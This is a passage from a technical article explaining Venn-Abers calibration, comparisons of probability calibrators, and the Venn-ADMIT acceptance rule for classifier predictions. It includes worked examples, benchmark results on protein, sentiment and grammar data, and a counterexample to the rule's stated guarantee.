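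Here the set is 0.2 wide because the trial label is one of five labels being averaged. In a block of 100 biopsies, the set would be 0.01 wide. Sparse data can widen the set further, because the trial label can also change the blocks. For a new biopsy with a score of 0.92, the label "cancer" gives a probability of 1. The label "benign" puts a benign case above the cancer at 0.90, so the algorithm merges downwards until it has a block of six with four cancers. The set is {0.67, 1}. Ordinary isotonic regression would have given this biopsy a probability of 1 based on two past cases.

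Such false certainty is common when a developer fits isotonic regression to the model's own training data. Vovk and Petej tested this on nine small datasets with six types of classifier. In all 54 combinations, at least one test case received a probability of 0 for its true class. According to *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022), a large gap between the two probabilities signals low confidence in the estimate, a signal that ordinary probabilistic predictors can't give.

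### Merging the two probabilities

Many uses require a single number, and the usual choice is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Vovk and Petej derive the merged probability p from log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the biopsy is benign, using p instead of p₀ adds ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p)] to the loss. If it is cancer, using p instead of p₁ adds ln(p₁/p). As p rises, the first amount grows and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, which gives p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For {0.60, 0.80}, p is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, slightly closer to one half than the midpoint of 0.70. For a Venn-Abers predictor, p is never exactly 0 or 1, so log loss stays finite.

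Merging the probabilities into one value loses the theoretical guarantee of calibration, as Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) note in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, though in their experiments the merged value was more accurate than existing methods. Merging also hides the width of the set. The sets {0.67, 1} and {0.745, 0.755} both merge to about 0.75, but a system that requires a lower Venn probability of at least 0.70 would accept only the second. Vovk and Petej merged the probabilities only to compare methods, and they recommend keeping the pair for actual predictions.

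### Faster versions and more than two classes

The original Venn-Abers method retrains the model twice for every new case, once with each trial label, so the set is sensitive to the model as well as to the calibration step. A highly flexible model may rely on just a few examples close to the new case, and the two probabilities can then be far apart even when the dataset is large. However, retraining a modern neural network twice for every patient is not feasible.

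Vovk and Petej tried a simplified version that trains the model once and calibrates it on the same training cases. They constructed an example in which it fails. Half of all cases have a one-in-three chance of being positive and the other half have a two-in-three chance, so the overall rate is one half. The model scores training cases in the first group 0, those in the second group 1, and every new case 2. Every new case therefore ranks above all the training cases, and the predictor returns a set close to {0.67, 1} each time. Even the smaller probability exceeds the overall rate of one half, which the corollary to the validity theorem rules out. The example is artificial, and the simplified version did about as well as the original in their experiments, but the example shows how a model that scores its training cases differently from new ones can undermine calibration.

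The inductive version, which Vovk, Petej and Fedorova introduced, keeps the guarantee by training the model once and fitting both isotonic regressions on a separate calibration set. After sorting the k calibration scores, the predictor can precompute both isotonic fits for every possible position of a new score, and each new case then takes time proportional to log k. However, the width of the set no longer reflects how the model would change with different training data. To avoid wasting data, the cross version uses each part of the data in turn for calibration and merges the results. It has no proof of calibration, although the experiments suggested that it was well calibrated.

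The counting procedure works the same way with more than two classes. Suppose a category holds 99 past biopsies: 60 benign, 30 low-grade cancers and 9 high-grade cancers. The predictor adds the new biopsy three times, once under each label, and returns the distributions (0.61, 0.30, 0.09), (0.60, 0.31, 0.09) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The lower Venn probability for "benign" is 0.60.

Isotonic regression is harder to extend to more than two classes because it needs a single score to rank the cases by. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-versus-rest scheme, which fits a separate binary calibrator for each class against all the others, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. If three calibrators return merged values of 0.66, 0.30 and 0.14, which total 1.10, rescaling gives about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. The validity theorem covers each class's pair of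 probabilities before merging, but not these rescaled values. For a rule that uses only the predicted class, the developer could instead keep that class's pair and use the smaller probability.

### Other outcomes and overlapping subgroups

Van der Laan and Alaa extend Venn calibration from two classes to any outcome and a wide range of loss functions. Their method tries every possible outcome for the new case, computes the single prediction that minimises the total loss within the case's category each time, and returns the set of these predictions. For squared error, the best prediction is the average. If 99 similar patients stayed in hospital for an average of 6 days and no stay can exceed 30 days, including the new patient's stay gives an average between 5.94 and 6.24 days. The prediction computed with the patient's true stay is perfectly calibrated, by the same symmetry argument as before.

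This works only if the outcome has limits. Otherwise, one hypothetical stay of a million days would distort the average, and the set would be unbounded. Petej and Vovk trim extreme values to the range of the calibration data, with an optional margin. The guarantee then applies to the trimmed outcome. With 999 calibration cases and the mildest trimming, the trimmed outcome equals the real one at least 99.8% of the time.

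With a quantile loss function, the generalised method produces conformal prediction intervals. The developer trains a model to predict, say, the 90th percentile of the prediction error, and the Venn step calibrates that percentile. The resulting intervals have 90% coverage among cases with the same calibrated percentile, which is more specific than marginal coverage, an average over all cases.

Van der Laan and Alaa also prove a result about the calibration set a developer actually has, whereas the validity theorem averages over all the sets that could have been drawn. Under some technical conditions, every member of the Venn-Abers set becomes calibrated for that set as the number of independent calibration cases, n, grows. The mean squared calibration error shrinks in proportion to n to the power −2/3, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases.

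Calibration over all patients can still conceal errors in a subgroup. A model might overstate the risk for men and understate it for women in such a way that the errors cancel at every predicted probability. Separate categories solve this for a few groups that don't overlap. If patients also differ by age, scanner and hospital, the categories multiply and soon hold too few cases. Venn multicalibration instead adds one correction per group to the model's predictions and fits all the corrections together. It does so once for each possible label of the new case. The resulting set contains a prediction f* that satisfies

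E[g(X) (Y − f*(X))] = 0 for every function g in a chosen class.

If the class contains an indicator for each group, the average prediction in every group equals the observed frequency there, even when groups overlap.

When the groups don't overlap, the correction is the average gap between outcomes and predictions. Suppose a group contains 99 past patients, the model's probabilities for them add up to 30, and 39 of them had cancer, so the outcomes exceed the predictions by 9 in total. For a new patient in this group with a predicted probability of 0.50, the correction is (9 − 0.50)/100 = 0.085 if the patient is healthy and (9 + 0.50)/100 = 0.095 if the patient has cancer. Adding each correction to 0.50 gives the probability set {0.585, 0.595}.

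This guarantee equates only averages over a whole group. Within the group, patients with a corrected prediction of 0.9 could still have cancer much less often than nine times in ten, provided that others have it more often than predicted. An additive correction can also push a prediction outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, a patient the model rated at 0.95 would get two corrected predictions above 1.

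Requiring calibration across many groups also widens the sets. Van der Laan and Alaa tested multicalibration on six datasets with numerical outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, using flexible functions of every feature in place of simple groups. The average width was 0.009 on a bicycle-rental dataset with 4,354 cases and 18 features, but 0.67 on a dataset about communities with 797 cases and 101 features. A set that covers two-thirds of the possible range reflects the shortage of data but gives little guidance. On all six datasets, the member of the set computed with the true outcome had a calibration error no higher than that of an ordinary point correction. But a user can't identify that member in practice, so the experiment supports the theory more than it shows that the predictor is usable.

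### How Venn-Abers compares with other calibrators

Manokhin and Grønhaug compared five calibration methods on 21 classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to recent neural networks for tabular data. They used 30 two-class datasets and split each into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth in rotation. They fitted each calibrator to cases the classifier had not trained on. The five methods were Venn-Abers, isotonic regression, Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores), beta calibration (which fits a more flexible curve), and Pearsonify (a recent method based on conformal prediction).

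Venn-Abers reduced log loss the most, by 14.2% on average, followed by beta calibration at 13.7% and Platt scaling at 9.8%. Isotonic regression increased it slightly, and Pearsonify increased it markedly. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of runs, compared with 63% for Venn-Abers and 50% for Platt scaling, but Venn-Abers had fewer extreme failures. Gains were much smaller on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, at 4.1% for Venn-Abers, 3.9% for beta calibration and 3.7% for isotonic regression. Venn-Abers increased processing time for new predictions by an average of 140%.

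The averages hide large differences between models. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, and generally harmed CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. It seldom improved the log loss of the best classifiers. Part of the harm may have come from training the calibrated models on fewer cases than the uncalibrated ones. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities from models that are good at both ranking and calibration. For XGBoost, a model of the first kind, Venn-Abers reduced log loss by 12.6% and helped in 85% of 150 tests. Beta calibration did slightly better on three of the five models of this kind.

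Berta and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with nearly 2,000 pairs of models and datasets, and found less favourable results for Venn-Abers. They applied every calibrator to the stored predictions of trained models, so the calibrated and uncalibrated versions came from the same model. They then ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others on the Brier score. On tabular data with two classes, Venn-Abers barely improved on no calibration. It came fourth on image data with two classes, though that test had only 13 pairs. On tabular data with more than two classes and classical models, the one-versus-rest version of Venn-Abers did worse than no calibration.

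The two comparisons measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. An average change in log loss heavily weights rare confident errors, which Venn-Abers is good at preventing, while a ranking by Brier score counts a tiny improvement as much as a huge one. Berta and colleagues also tuned their models and, in one of the tabular tests, included only highly competitive ones, which left less to correct. They found that smooth curves generally beat methods that produce steps. An isotonic fit gives every case in a block the same probability, so it discards any differences between their scores.

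On this evidence, beta calibration looks at least as good as Venn-Abers for a hospital choosing a general-purpose calibrator, and it needs less computation. But both comparisons scored a single probability per class, so they provide little evidence about the probability set. Neither tested whether the smaller of the two probabilities is a good basis for deciding which predictions to accept.

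## The Venn-ADMIT rule for accepting or rejecting a prediction

Schmaltz and Rasooly built the Venn-ADMIT predictor to decide whether to accept a classifier's prediction. They designed it for text and protein sequences, which lack ready-made attributes for sorting cases, such as a patient's age or the make of a scanner. It instead groups each new case with past cases that lie about as far from the training data and whose nearest training examples the network handled equally well. It accepts a prediction only if a label set computed from similar past cases contains exactly one class and the lower Venn probability for that class reaches a threshold, which was 0.90 in the main experiments.

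### A vote of the nearest training examples

A network converts each input into long lists of numbers before it scores the classes. Schmaltz and Rasooly add a small layer that produces the scores and also gives each case a list of 1,000 or 2,000 numbers that act as coordinates. Two cases count as similar when the straight-line distance between their coordinates is small. Training shapes the coordinates, so two slides can be close even if few of their pixels match.

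Nearest-neighbour methods are much older than modern neural networks. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, explains that, unlike in the older methods, the network learns the distances and each training example has the network's own prediction as well as its true label. A developer can therefore see which of the training examples nearest to a new case the network got wrong.

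The next step is to approximate the network by a weighted vote of the 25 nearest training examples. As Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) set out in an early draft of the paper, *Approximate Conditional Coverage via Neural Model Approximations*, the approximate score of a new case x for class c is

score(c) = b + Σ wₖ · [tanh(fₖ) + g · yₖ].

The sum runs over the 25 neighbours. For neighbour k, fₖ is the network's own score for class c, which tanh maps to between −1 and 1. The label yₖ is 1 if the neighbour's true class is c and −1 otherwise. The weight wₖ is proportional to exp(−distance/η), so it shrinks quickly with distance, and the 25 weights sum to one. The constants b and g differ between classes, while η is shared, so three classes require fitting seven numbers. The developer fits them on a separate set of cases so that the vote predicts the same classes as the network, without using those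 cases' true labels.

The table shows an invented example for the class "cancer", using three neighbours instead of 25, with b = 0, g = 1 and η = 1.

| Neighbour | Distance | Weight | Network's squeezed score | True class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 | cancer | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | benign | −0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | −0.7 | benign | −0.15 |

The contributions add up to 1.06. If the score for "benign" is −1.06, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives cancer a probability of 0.89. The second neighbour adds little to the score because the network called it cancer and it was benign, so its two terms nearly cancel. A new case whose neighbours are mostly cases the network got wrong therefore tends to get a weak score for every class.

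The vote was about as accurate as the network it imitates. Both got 77% of the amino acids right on one protein test set, and on a set of Twitter messages the vote scored 79% and the network 78%. Schmaltz and Rasooly therefore use the vote's prediction in place of the network's. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, adds that the network tends to be unreliable on inputs where the two disagree. His newer method, however, drops the explicit vote and keeps only the signals described next.

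### Match count and distance

The match count, q, measures how well the network handled the training examples nearest a new case. The predictor goes through up to 25 of these examples, starting with the nearest. For each one, it checks whether the network predicted the same class as the vote predicts for the new case, and whether the network's prediction was right. It counts the examples that pass both checks and stops at the first failure. If the three nearest examples pass and the fourth fails, q is 3, even if the other 21 would pass. The other signal is the distance from the new case to its nearest training example.

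The table shows the protein validation data sorted by these two signals. Each residue (one amino acid in the chain) can belong to a helix, a strand or some other shape. The nearer group holds 43% of the residues and the farther group 57%.

| Match count | Share of residues | Accuracy | Accuracy, nearer group | Accuracy, farther group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 24% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
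| Any | 100% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The 54% of residues with a match count between 1 and 24 must have had an accuracy of about 0.75. So the match count separates good predictions from bad ones far better than distance does. Among residues with a match count of 25, distance adds only two points on average, though its effect varies by shape. Accuracy on true helices was 0.98 in both distance groups, while accuracy on "other" residues fell from 0.94 in the nearer group to 0.87 in the farther one, and accuracy on strands fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

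### The rule, step by step

For a 90% requirement, the predictor handles a new case as follows.

1. It finds the 25 nearest training examples and computes the vote's class probabilities, the predicted class, the match count and the distance to the nearest example.
2. It collects the calibration cases with the same match count and a similar distance. These form the band. In the experiments, "similar" meant within one standard deviation, measured on the distances of correctly predicted calibration cases with a match count of at least 1.
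3. For each class, it takes the cases in the band that truly belong to that class and finds the cut-off that 90% of them reach, where each case is scored by the vote's probability for its true class. The label set contains the predicted class and any other class whose probability for the new case reaches that class's cut-off.
4. It rejects the case unless the label set contains exactly one class.
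5. Within the band, it keeps only the calibration cases with the same predicted class and the same label set as the new case. This is the Venn category. It adds the new case once with each possible label and takes the smallest resulting probability for the predicted class.
6. It accepts the prediction if this lower Venn probability is at least 0.90, and rejects it otherwise.

Step 3 runs label-conditional conformal prediction separately in each band. Schmaltz and Rasooly call the resulting label sets ADMIT sets. Step 5 needs a label set for every calibration case as well as the new one, so the final version of the method uses two calibration sets, one to compute the cut-offs and another to count outcomes. The band is centred on the new case, so it moves from one case to the next and isn't, strictly speaking, a fixed category. This matters for whether the paper's formal guarantee, Proposition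 1, holds.

Step 3 is, in effect, a rough test of whether the model is at least 90% accurate on every class within the band, because a class's cut-off can drop abruptly when accuracy falls below that level. Suppose a band contains 1,000 true helices and the model labels 950 of them correctly. If the developer sorts them by the probability the model gave to "helix", starting with the lowest, the 50 mistakes come first, with probabilities near zero. The 100th case is a correct prediction, and its probability, perhaps 0.96, becomes the cut-off. If the model labels only 850 correctly, the first 150 cases are mistakes, and the cut-off falls to about 0.04. This low cut-off adds "helix" to the label sets of many residues that the model called something else, so those sets gain a second label and the rule rejects them.

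The rule also rejects a case if any class has fewer than 1,000 calibration cases in the band, because the label set then automatically contains every class. Schmaltz and Rasooly chose 1,000 as the minimum because, under exchangeability, coverage in a band of that size should stay within about two percentage points of 90%. They lowered the minimum to 100 for a grammar task with few examples of the rare class, and accepted more variable results.

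The predicted class is always in the label set, even if its probability is below the cut-off, so no set is empty. But a low-probability prediction may share a category with high-probability ones and appear as reliable as they are. This should rarely matter when q is 25, because all 25 neighbours vote for the same class and the probabilities are uniformly high. The risk is greater when q is lower.

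In their early draft, Schmaltz and Rasooly averaged the probabilities from the different trial labels. If the classes in the label set had a total probability below 0.90, they kept adding the next most probable class until the total reached 0.90, rather than rejecting the case. The final version uses the smallest probability instead of the average, which makes little difference in a category with hundreds of cases.

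Because the categories consist of real examples, a reviewer can look up the training cases behind a decision. A pathologist who doubts an accepted reading could look at the 25 slides that the system ranked as most similar. Schmaltz and Rasooly also suggest adding known attributes, such as a demographic group, to a category's definition so that the calibration holds for each group. But each added attribute splits the calibration data further, and a band with too few cases leads to rejection.

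### One residue, three decisions

For example, the vote might give a residue a probability of 0.96 for "helix", 0.04 for "other" and almost nothing for "strand". Whether the rule accepts "helix" depends on the residue's match count and distance. The cut-offs below come from the protein validation data. Each real band has its own values, so these are computed over the whole nearer or farther group. The category counts are invented.

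| | q = 25, nearer | q = 25, farther | q = 0, nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for "helix" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Cut-off for "strand" | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Cut-off for "other" | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Label set | {helix} | {helix, other} | {helix} |
| Helices in the category | 1,960 of 2,000 | not needed | 700 of 1,000 |
| Lower Venn probability | 0.980 | not needed | 0.699 |
| Decision | accept | reject | reject |

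In the first column, only "helix" reaches its cut-off. The new residue joins 2,000 past ones, of which 1,960 were helices. The share of helices is 1,961/2,001 with the trial label "helix" and 1,960/2,001 with either of the other labels. The smaller share is 0.980, so the rule accepts the prediction.

In the second column, the residue lies farther from the training data, where the model missed more than a tenth of the true "other" residues. The cut-off for "other" is therefore only 0.03, so the residue's probability of 0.04 puts "other" in the label set. The rule rejects the case at step 4 without counting any outcomes.

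The third column shows why the rule needs the Venn step. With a match count of 0, the model is wrong so often that all three cut-offs are low, but "other" at 0.04 is still below its cut-off of 0.16. The label set is therefore {helix}, and a system that used label sets alone would accept it. Only the count of past outcomes, 700 helices out of 1,000, shows that such predictions are often wrong.

### Two safeguards

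For higher-risk settings, Schmaltz and Rasooly recommend a stricter default of rejecting every case with a match count below 25. The system then acts only when the 25 most similar training examples all had the predicted class and the network classified all of them correctly. This restriction is easy to explain to a user and needs no extra computation.

The number of cases it excludes depends on the model and the data. In the early draft, 92% of ordinary film reviews had a match count of 25, compared with 35% of Twitter messages, 31% of words in the grammar test, and 25% and 16% of residues in the two protein tests. A hospital with a weak model would have to send most of its cases elsewhere.

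The other safeguard deals with cases that fit their category poorly. A new case might have the right match count, distance and label set, yet lie far from the category's members and close to calibration cases in other categories. To detect this, the predictor runs a second weighted vote over the whole calibration set. The weights again fall with distance and add up to one. If the weights of the category's members sum to s, the new case enters the Venn count with a weight of 1/s instead of 1.

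In the earlier example of a category with 99 past biopsies, 93 of them cancers, the lower Venn probability for "cancer" was 0.93. If the category's members hold only a fifth of the weight, the new case counts five times, and the lower Venn probability falls to

93 / (99 + 5) = 93/104 ≈ 0.894,

which is just below the threshold of 0.90. In this category, the rule starts to reject cases once the share falls below about 23%.

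With a weight other than 1, the method is no longer standard Venn prediction, so the validity theorem doesn't cover it. But the extra weight can only reduce the lower Venn probability, so for a given category it can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. It has much less effect in large categories. If a category contained 990 past cases, 930 of them predicted correctly, the rule would reject the new case only if the category held less than about 2.3% of the weight. This may explain why the weighting made a substantial difference only in the grammar task, where the minimum sample was 100 instead of 1,000.

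The second vote requires comparing each new case with the entire calibration set. When this is too slow, Schmaltz and Rasooly suggest leaving out the weighting and relying on the restriction to q = 25. They consider this reasonable if the model is accurate enough for most cases to pass and a person reviews the rest.

### The test data and the networks

The protein task came from TAPE, a public benchmark. The researchers had about 560,000 labelled residues for fitting and calibration, and two test sets, TS115 with 29,704 residues and CASP12 with 7,256. They developed the method on a separate protein set of 144,000 residues.

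In the sentiment task, the model classifies a text as positive or negative. It was trained on 3,400 film reviews, and another 16,000 reviews were used for fitting and calibration. With the same training and calibration data, it was tested on 488 further reviews and, separately, on 4,750 Twitter messages, which are much shorter and cover different subjects.

The grammar task is to decide whether each word in a text contains an error. The training and calibration data were essays by people learning English, while the 92,597 test words came from student essays and news articles. Only 7% of the test words were errors.

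All the networks belong to the generation of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the protein network was not among the best of its time. The figures below show how the rule behaved with models of low, medium and high accuracy, but a current network would produce different match counts and acceptance rates.

### Accuracy and acceptance rates

Schmaltz and Rasooly compared the rule with several conformal methods, treating a one-label set as an acceptance and anything larger as a rejection. All methods used an error level of 0.10. The table includes the ADMIT sets without the Venn step and two outside methods. One of these, RAPS, builds adaptive conformal sets by adding classes in order of probability and penalises large sets. The other, localised conformal sets, gives more weight to calibration cases close to the new one. Each entry gives the accuracy among accepted predictions,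 followed by the acceptance rate.

| Test data | Model, all cases | Adaptive conformal | Localised conformal | ADMIT sets alone | Venn-ADMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein, TS115 | 0.77 | 0.90 at 48% | 0.91 at 49% | 0.88 at 43% | 0.96 at 24% |
| Protein, CASP12 | 0.71 | 0.86 at 36% | 0.90 at 30% | 0.83 at 34% | 0.93 at 16% |
| Film reviews | 0.93 | 0.96 at 93% | 0.95 at 88% | 0.94 at 82% | 0.94 at 76% |
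| Twitter messages | 0.79 | 0.86 at 61% | 0.94 at 28% | 0.94 at 33% | 0.95 at 29% |
| Grammar | 0.93 | 0.94 at 83% | 0.95 at 91% | 0.92 at 22% | 0.99 at 5% |

On TS115, accepting every prediction would have meant about 6,800 errors. Venn-ADMIT accepted predictions for about 7,100 residues, of which about 285 were wrong. The rejected residues have to be handled by a person or another system, although the model was right on about 71% of them, or around 16,000.

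On TS115, the adaptive conformal sets accepted twice as many residues as Venn-ADMIT and still averaged 0.90 accuracy, so a user who needed only 90% accuracy overall would have preferred them. Because every method ran at the same error level, the table doesn't separate each method's quality from the share of predictions it accepted. Tightening the conformal methods until they also accepted 24% would have been a more informative test. The main tables also omit the simplest alternative, a cut-off on the model's highest probability, set to give the same acceptance rate.

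On the film reviews, Venn-ADMIT did worse than its competitors. It accepted about 370 of the 488 reviews with around 22 errors, while the adaptive conformal sets accepted about 450 with around 18. With so few reviews, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but accepting fewer of them brought no visible benefit. The model was already 93% accurate, above the required 90%, so there was little need to reject predictions.

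The model was more than 90% accurate on the film reviews used to calibrate the plain conformal predictor, so the predictor returned a single label for every review. It also returned a single label for every Twitter message, but only 79% of those labels were correct. The share of cases with a match count of 25 fell from 92% on film reviews to 35% on Twitter, and Venn-ADMIT's acceptance rate fell with it, from 76% to 29%. Of the roughly 1,400 Twitter predictions it accepted, 95% were correct. The localised conformal sets did almost as well, with 94% accuracy and a 28% acceptance rate, so most of the benefit on this test came from taking a case's neighbours into account rather than from the Venn step in particular.

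The Venn step mattered more on the protein data. The ADMIT sets alone accepted 43% of TS115 with an accuracy of 0.88. Adding the Venn step removed nearly half of those acceptances and raised accuracy to 0.96. The remaining acceptances were almost exactly the residues with a match count (q) of 25, which made up 25% of the test set. Simply accepting every residue with q = 25 would probably have worked about as well here. On the grammar test, by contrast, 31% of the words had q = 25, but the full rule accepted only 5%.

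### Accuracy in the worst class

Schmaltz and Rasooly aimed for an accuracy of at least 0.90 among accepted cases of every true class, not just on average. The next table gives each method's lowest accuracy on any class.

| Test data | Adaptive conformal | Localised conformal | ADMIT sets alone | Venn-ADMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein, TS115 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Protein, CASP12 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
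| Film reviews | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Twitter messages | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Grammar | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The best evidence for Venn-ADMIT is that it never fell below 0.87, while each of the other methods fell below 0.80 on at least one dataset. On TS115, the adaptive conformal sets' accuracy of 0.96 on helices obscured an accuracy of 0.82 on "other" residues.

The ADMIT sets score low even though they have a separate coverage guarantee for every true class in every band. Within a band, the sets that leave out the true class can still be concentrated among the one-label sets.

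The most extreme case is in the grammar data, where the adaptive conformal sets accepted roughly 4,600 words that were really errors but labelled only 34% of them as errors. The remaining 3,000 or so passed as correct. Accuracy among all accepted words was still 0.94 because errors were so rare. Venn-ADMIT correctly labelled 92% of the errors it accepted, but mainly because it accepted very few. Accepted errors made up less than 1% of all words, so the rule rejected at least six in seven of the errors in the test.

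Schmaltz and Rasooly also ran the grammar test with the two safeguards switched on and off.

| Version of the rule | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted | Accuracy on accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 12% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Only q = 25 | 9% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Only weighting | 5% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Both | 5% | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Without the safeguards, the counting rule missed its target badly on the rare class, even though it required a lower Venn probability of 0.90 for every accepted prediction. The category counts came from learners' essays, and the news articles in the test were a different kind of text. Restricting acceptance to q = 25 recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 0.89. Weighting brought it to 0.92 but removed almost half the remaining acceptances. With at most a few hundred accepted errors, the difference between the two figures may be chance.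 Once the weighting was in place, adding the restriction changed none of the published figures on any of the five test sets, so its purpose is to guard against failures that these tests didn't contain.

These class figures give the share of accepted errors that the system labelled "error". A teacher needs to know how often a word labelled "error" really is one, and the published figures are too rounded to show this. Accuracy on the roughly 4,600 accepted correct words is reported as 1.00, so the system could have wrongly labelled up to about 23 of them "error". If it accepted 200 true errors and labelled 184 of them correctly, at least 89% of its "error" labels would be right. If it accepted only 50 and labelled 46 correctly, the figure could be as low as 67%.

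### The shortfall on CASP12

CASP12 is the one test where Venn-ADMIT missed its target for individual classes. Accuracy among accepted predictions was 0.96 for helices but 0.87 for strands and 0.89 for other residues. Without the safeguards, it was 0.85 for strands and 0.90 for other residues, so the safeguards helped slightly with strands but not enough to reach the target. The model was weaker here than on TS115, with an overall accuracy of 0.71.

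These two results rest on few cases. The accepted strands were about 1% of the test set, or some 70 residues, and an accuracy of 0.87 on 70 independent cases is compatible with a true accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.93. The accepted "other" residues numbered about 435, which gives a range from about 0.86 to 0.92. Both ranges include 0.90, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because residues in the same protein resemble each other. The successes need the same caution, since the 0.92 for strands on TS115 comes from only about 900 accepted residues.

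## What can be guaranteed about accepted predictions

Schmaltz and Rasooly support the Venn-ADMIT rule with a formal guarantee as well as test results. Their Proposition 1 states that accepted predictions are right at least as often as the threshold requires, provided that the calibration cases and new cases within a band are independent draws from one distribution. With Y = 1 for a correct prediction and a threshold of 1 − α, the claim is

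P(Y = 1 | the rule accepts) ≥ 1 − α.

A simple counterexample shows that the proposition is false as stated. The only proof given is an incorrect remark that it follows directly from the Venn validity theorem.

### Why the Venn theorem doesn't cover accepted predictions

Suppose a category holds 100 past cases and the model was right about k of them. The two Venn probabilities that the new prediction is right are k/101 and (k + 1)/101. The rule accepts the prediction if the smaller probability is at least 0.90, which requires k to be 91 or more.

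The validity theorem concerns the probability computed with the true label, which is k/101 if the new prediction is wrong and (k + 1)/101 if it is right. This probability reaches 0.90 when k is at least 91, or when k is 90 and the new prediction is right. The theorem therefore covers cases with k = 90 only when the prediction is right, which raises the average. No system can accept cases by this rule, because it would already have to know whether the prediction was right.

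The following counterexample doesn't come from the literature, but it can be checked with a binomial calculator. Suppose the model's true accuracy in this category is 85%. By chance, at least 91 of the 100 past predictions are correct in about 5.5% of calibration samples, and in those samples the rule accepts the new prediction. But the new case is independent of the calibration cases, so the accepted predictions are still right only 85% of the time. The event in the theorem has a probability of about 9.3%, and 91% of the predictions in it are right, as the theorem requires.

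The label-set step doesn't prevent this, because a category with low accuracy can still produce one-label sets, as the protein example showed.

The table repeats the calculation for other category sizes and accuracies, always with a threshold of 0.90.

| Past cases in the category | True accuracy | Correct cases needed | Samples in which the rule accepts | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
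| 9 | 0.85 | 9 | 23% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 91 | 5.5% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 91 | 33% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 901 | about one in a million | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 901 | 14% | 0.89 |

When a category has 1,000 past cases, the rule almost never accepts it if it falls five points short of the required level. The rule still accepts one in seven categories of this size that fall one point short, but a one-point shortfall rarely matters. The proposition is therefore nearly true for large categories but unreliable for small ones.

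Schmaltz and Rasooly set a minimum sample size of 1,000 for most tasks and 100 for the grammar task. These minimums apply to the cases used to set the label-set cut-offs, not to the Venn category, so they help only indirectly. When the model is accurate, the two groups should be similar in size, so the grammar task is the most likely to have small Venn categories. Small categories may be one reason the rule missed its target on that task without the safeguards.

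Pooling many categories can hide the problem. Suppose a system has 1,000 categories with 100 past cases each, and the model's accuracy is 85% in 900 of them and 95% in the other 100. The rule accepts about 50 of the weaker categories and 97 of the stronger ones. If all categories receive equally many new cases, accuracy across the accepted cases is about 92%, which meets the requirement, even though a third of those cases come from categories where accuracy is only 85%, which is too low.

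No other rule could satisfy the proposition either, unless it never accepted anything. If every case belongs to one category with an accuracy of 0.85, the predictions accepted by any rule that uses only the calibration data will also have an accuracy of 0.85. A workable guarantee must limit how often an unlucky calibration sample leads to a bad acceptance.

Two further propositions extend the claim to the two safeguards. Rejecting every case with a match count below 25 preserves the guarantee if it holds within each band, because this removes whole bands. The argument for the weighting is weaker. Schmaltz and Rasooly note that extra weight can only turn acceptances into rejections, but fewer acceptances don't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the rule accepts 1,000 predictions, 920 of them right. If the weighting rejects 500 of these, including 480 correct ones, the remaining 500 are only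 88% accurate. The weighting should usually remove the worse predictions, as it did in the grammar test, but that is an empirical result.

### The moving band

Proposition 1 also assumes that the new case and the calibration cases in its band have the same distribution. But the rule centres the band on the new case, while the calibration cases can lie anywhere in it.

Vovk and Petej require a taxonomy to sort cases into groups that don't overlap. The moving band can't do this. With a radius of 1, cases at distances 2 and 2.8 from the training data share a band, and so do cases at 2.8 and 3.6, but cases at 2 and 3.6 don't.

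This matters when reliability changes with distance. Suppose the new case is at distance 3, so its band runs from 2 to 4. The band holds 800 past cases between 2 and 3, where the model is 95% accurate, and 200 between 3 and 4, where it is 80% accurate. The model was right about 920 of the 1,000, so the rule accepts. But the new case lies where accuracy is falling from 95% to 80%, and the model's chance of being right about it may be about 88%. If the band were fixed at 2 to 4, new cases would be spread across it as the old ones were, and 92% would be the correct average.

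In this example, the moving band overstates reliability because cases become rarer with distance, as they are likely to do at the outer edge of the data. The bias should be small when the match count is 25, because at that count average accuracy in the protein data varied little with distance.

A developer can avoid the problem by using separate data to fix the band boundaries before calibration. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that label sets keep their coverage after selection if the selection rule is symmetric, meaning it treats every case alike. A fixed band meets this condition, unlike one drawn around the new case.

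### An exact bound for each category

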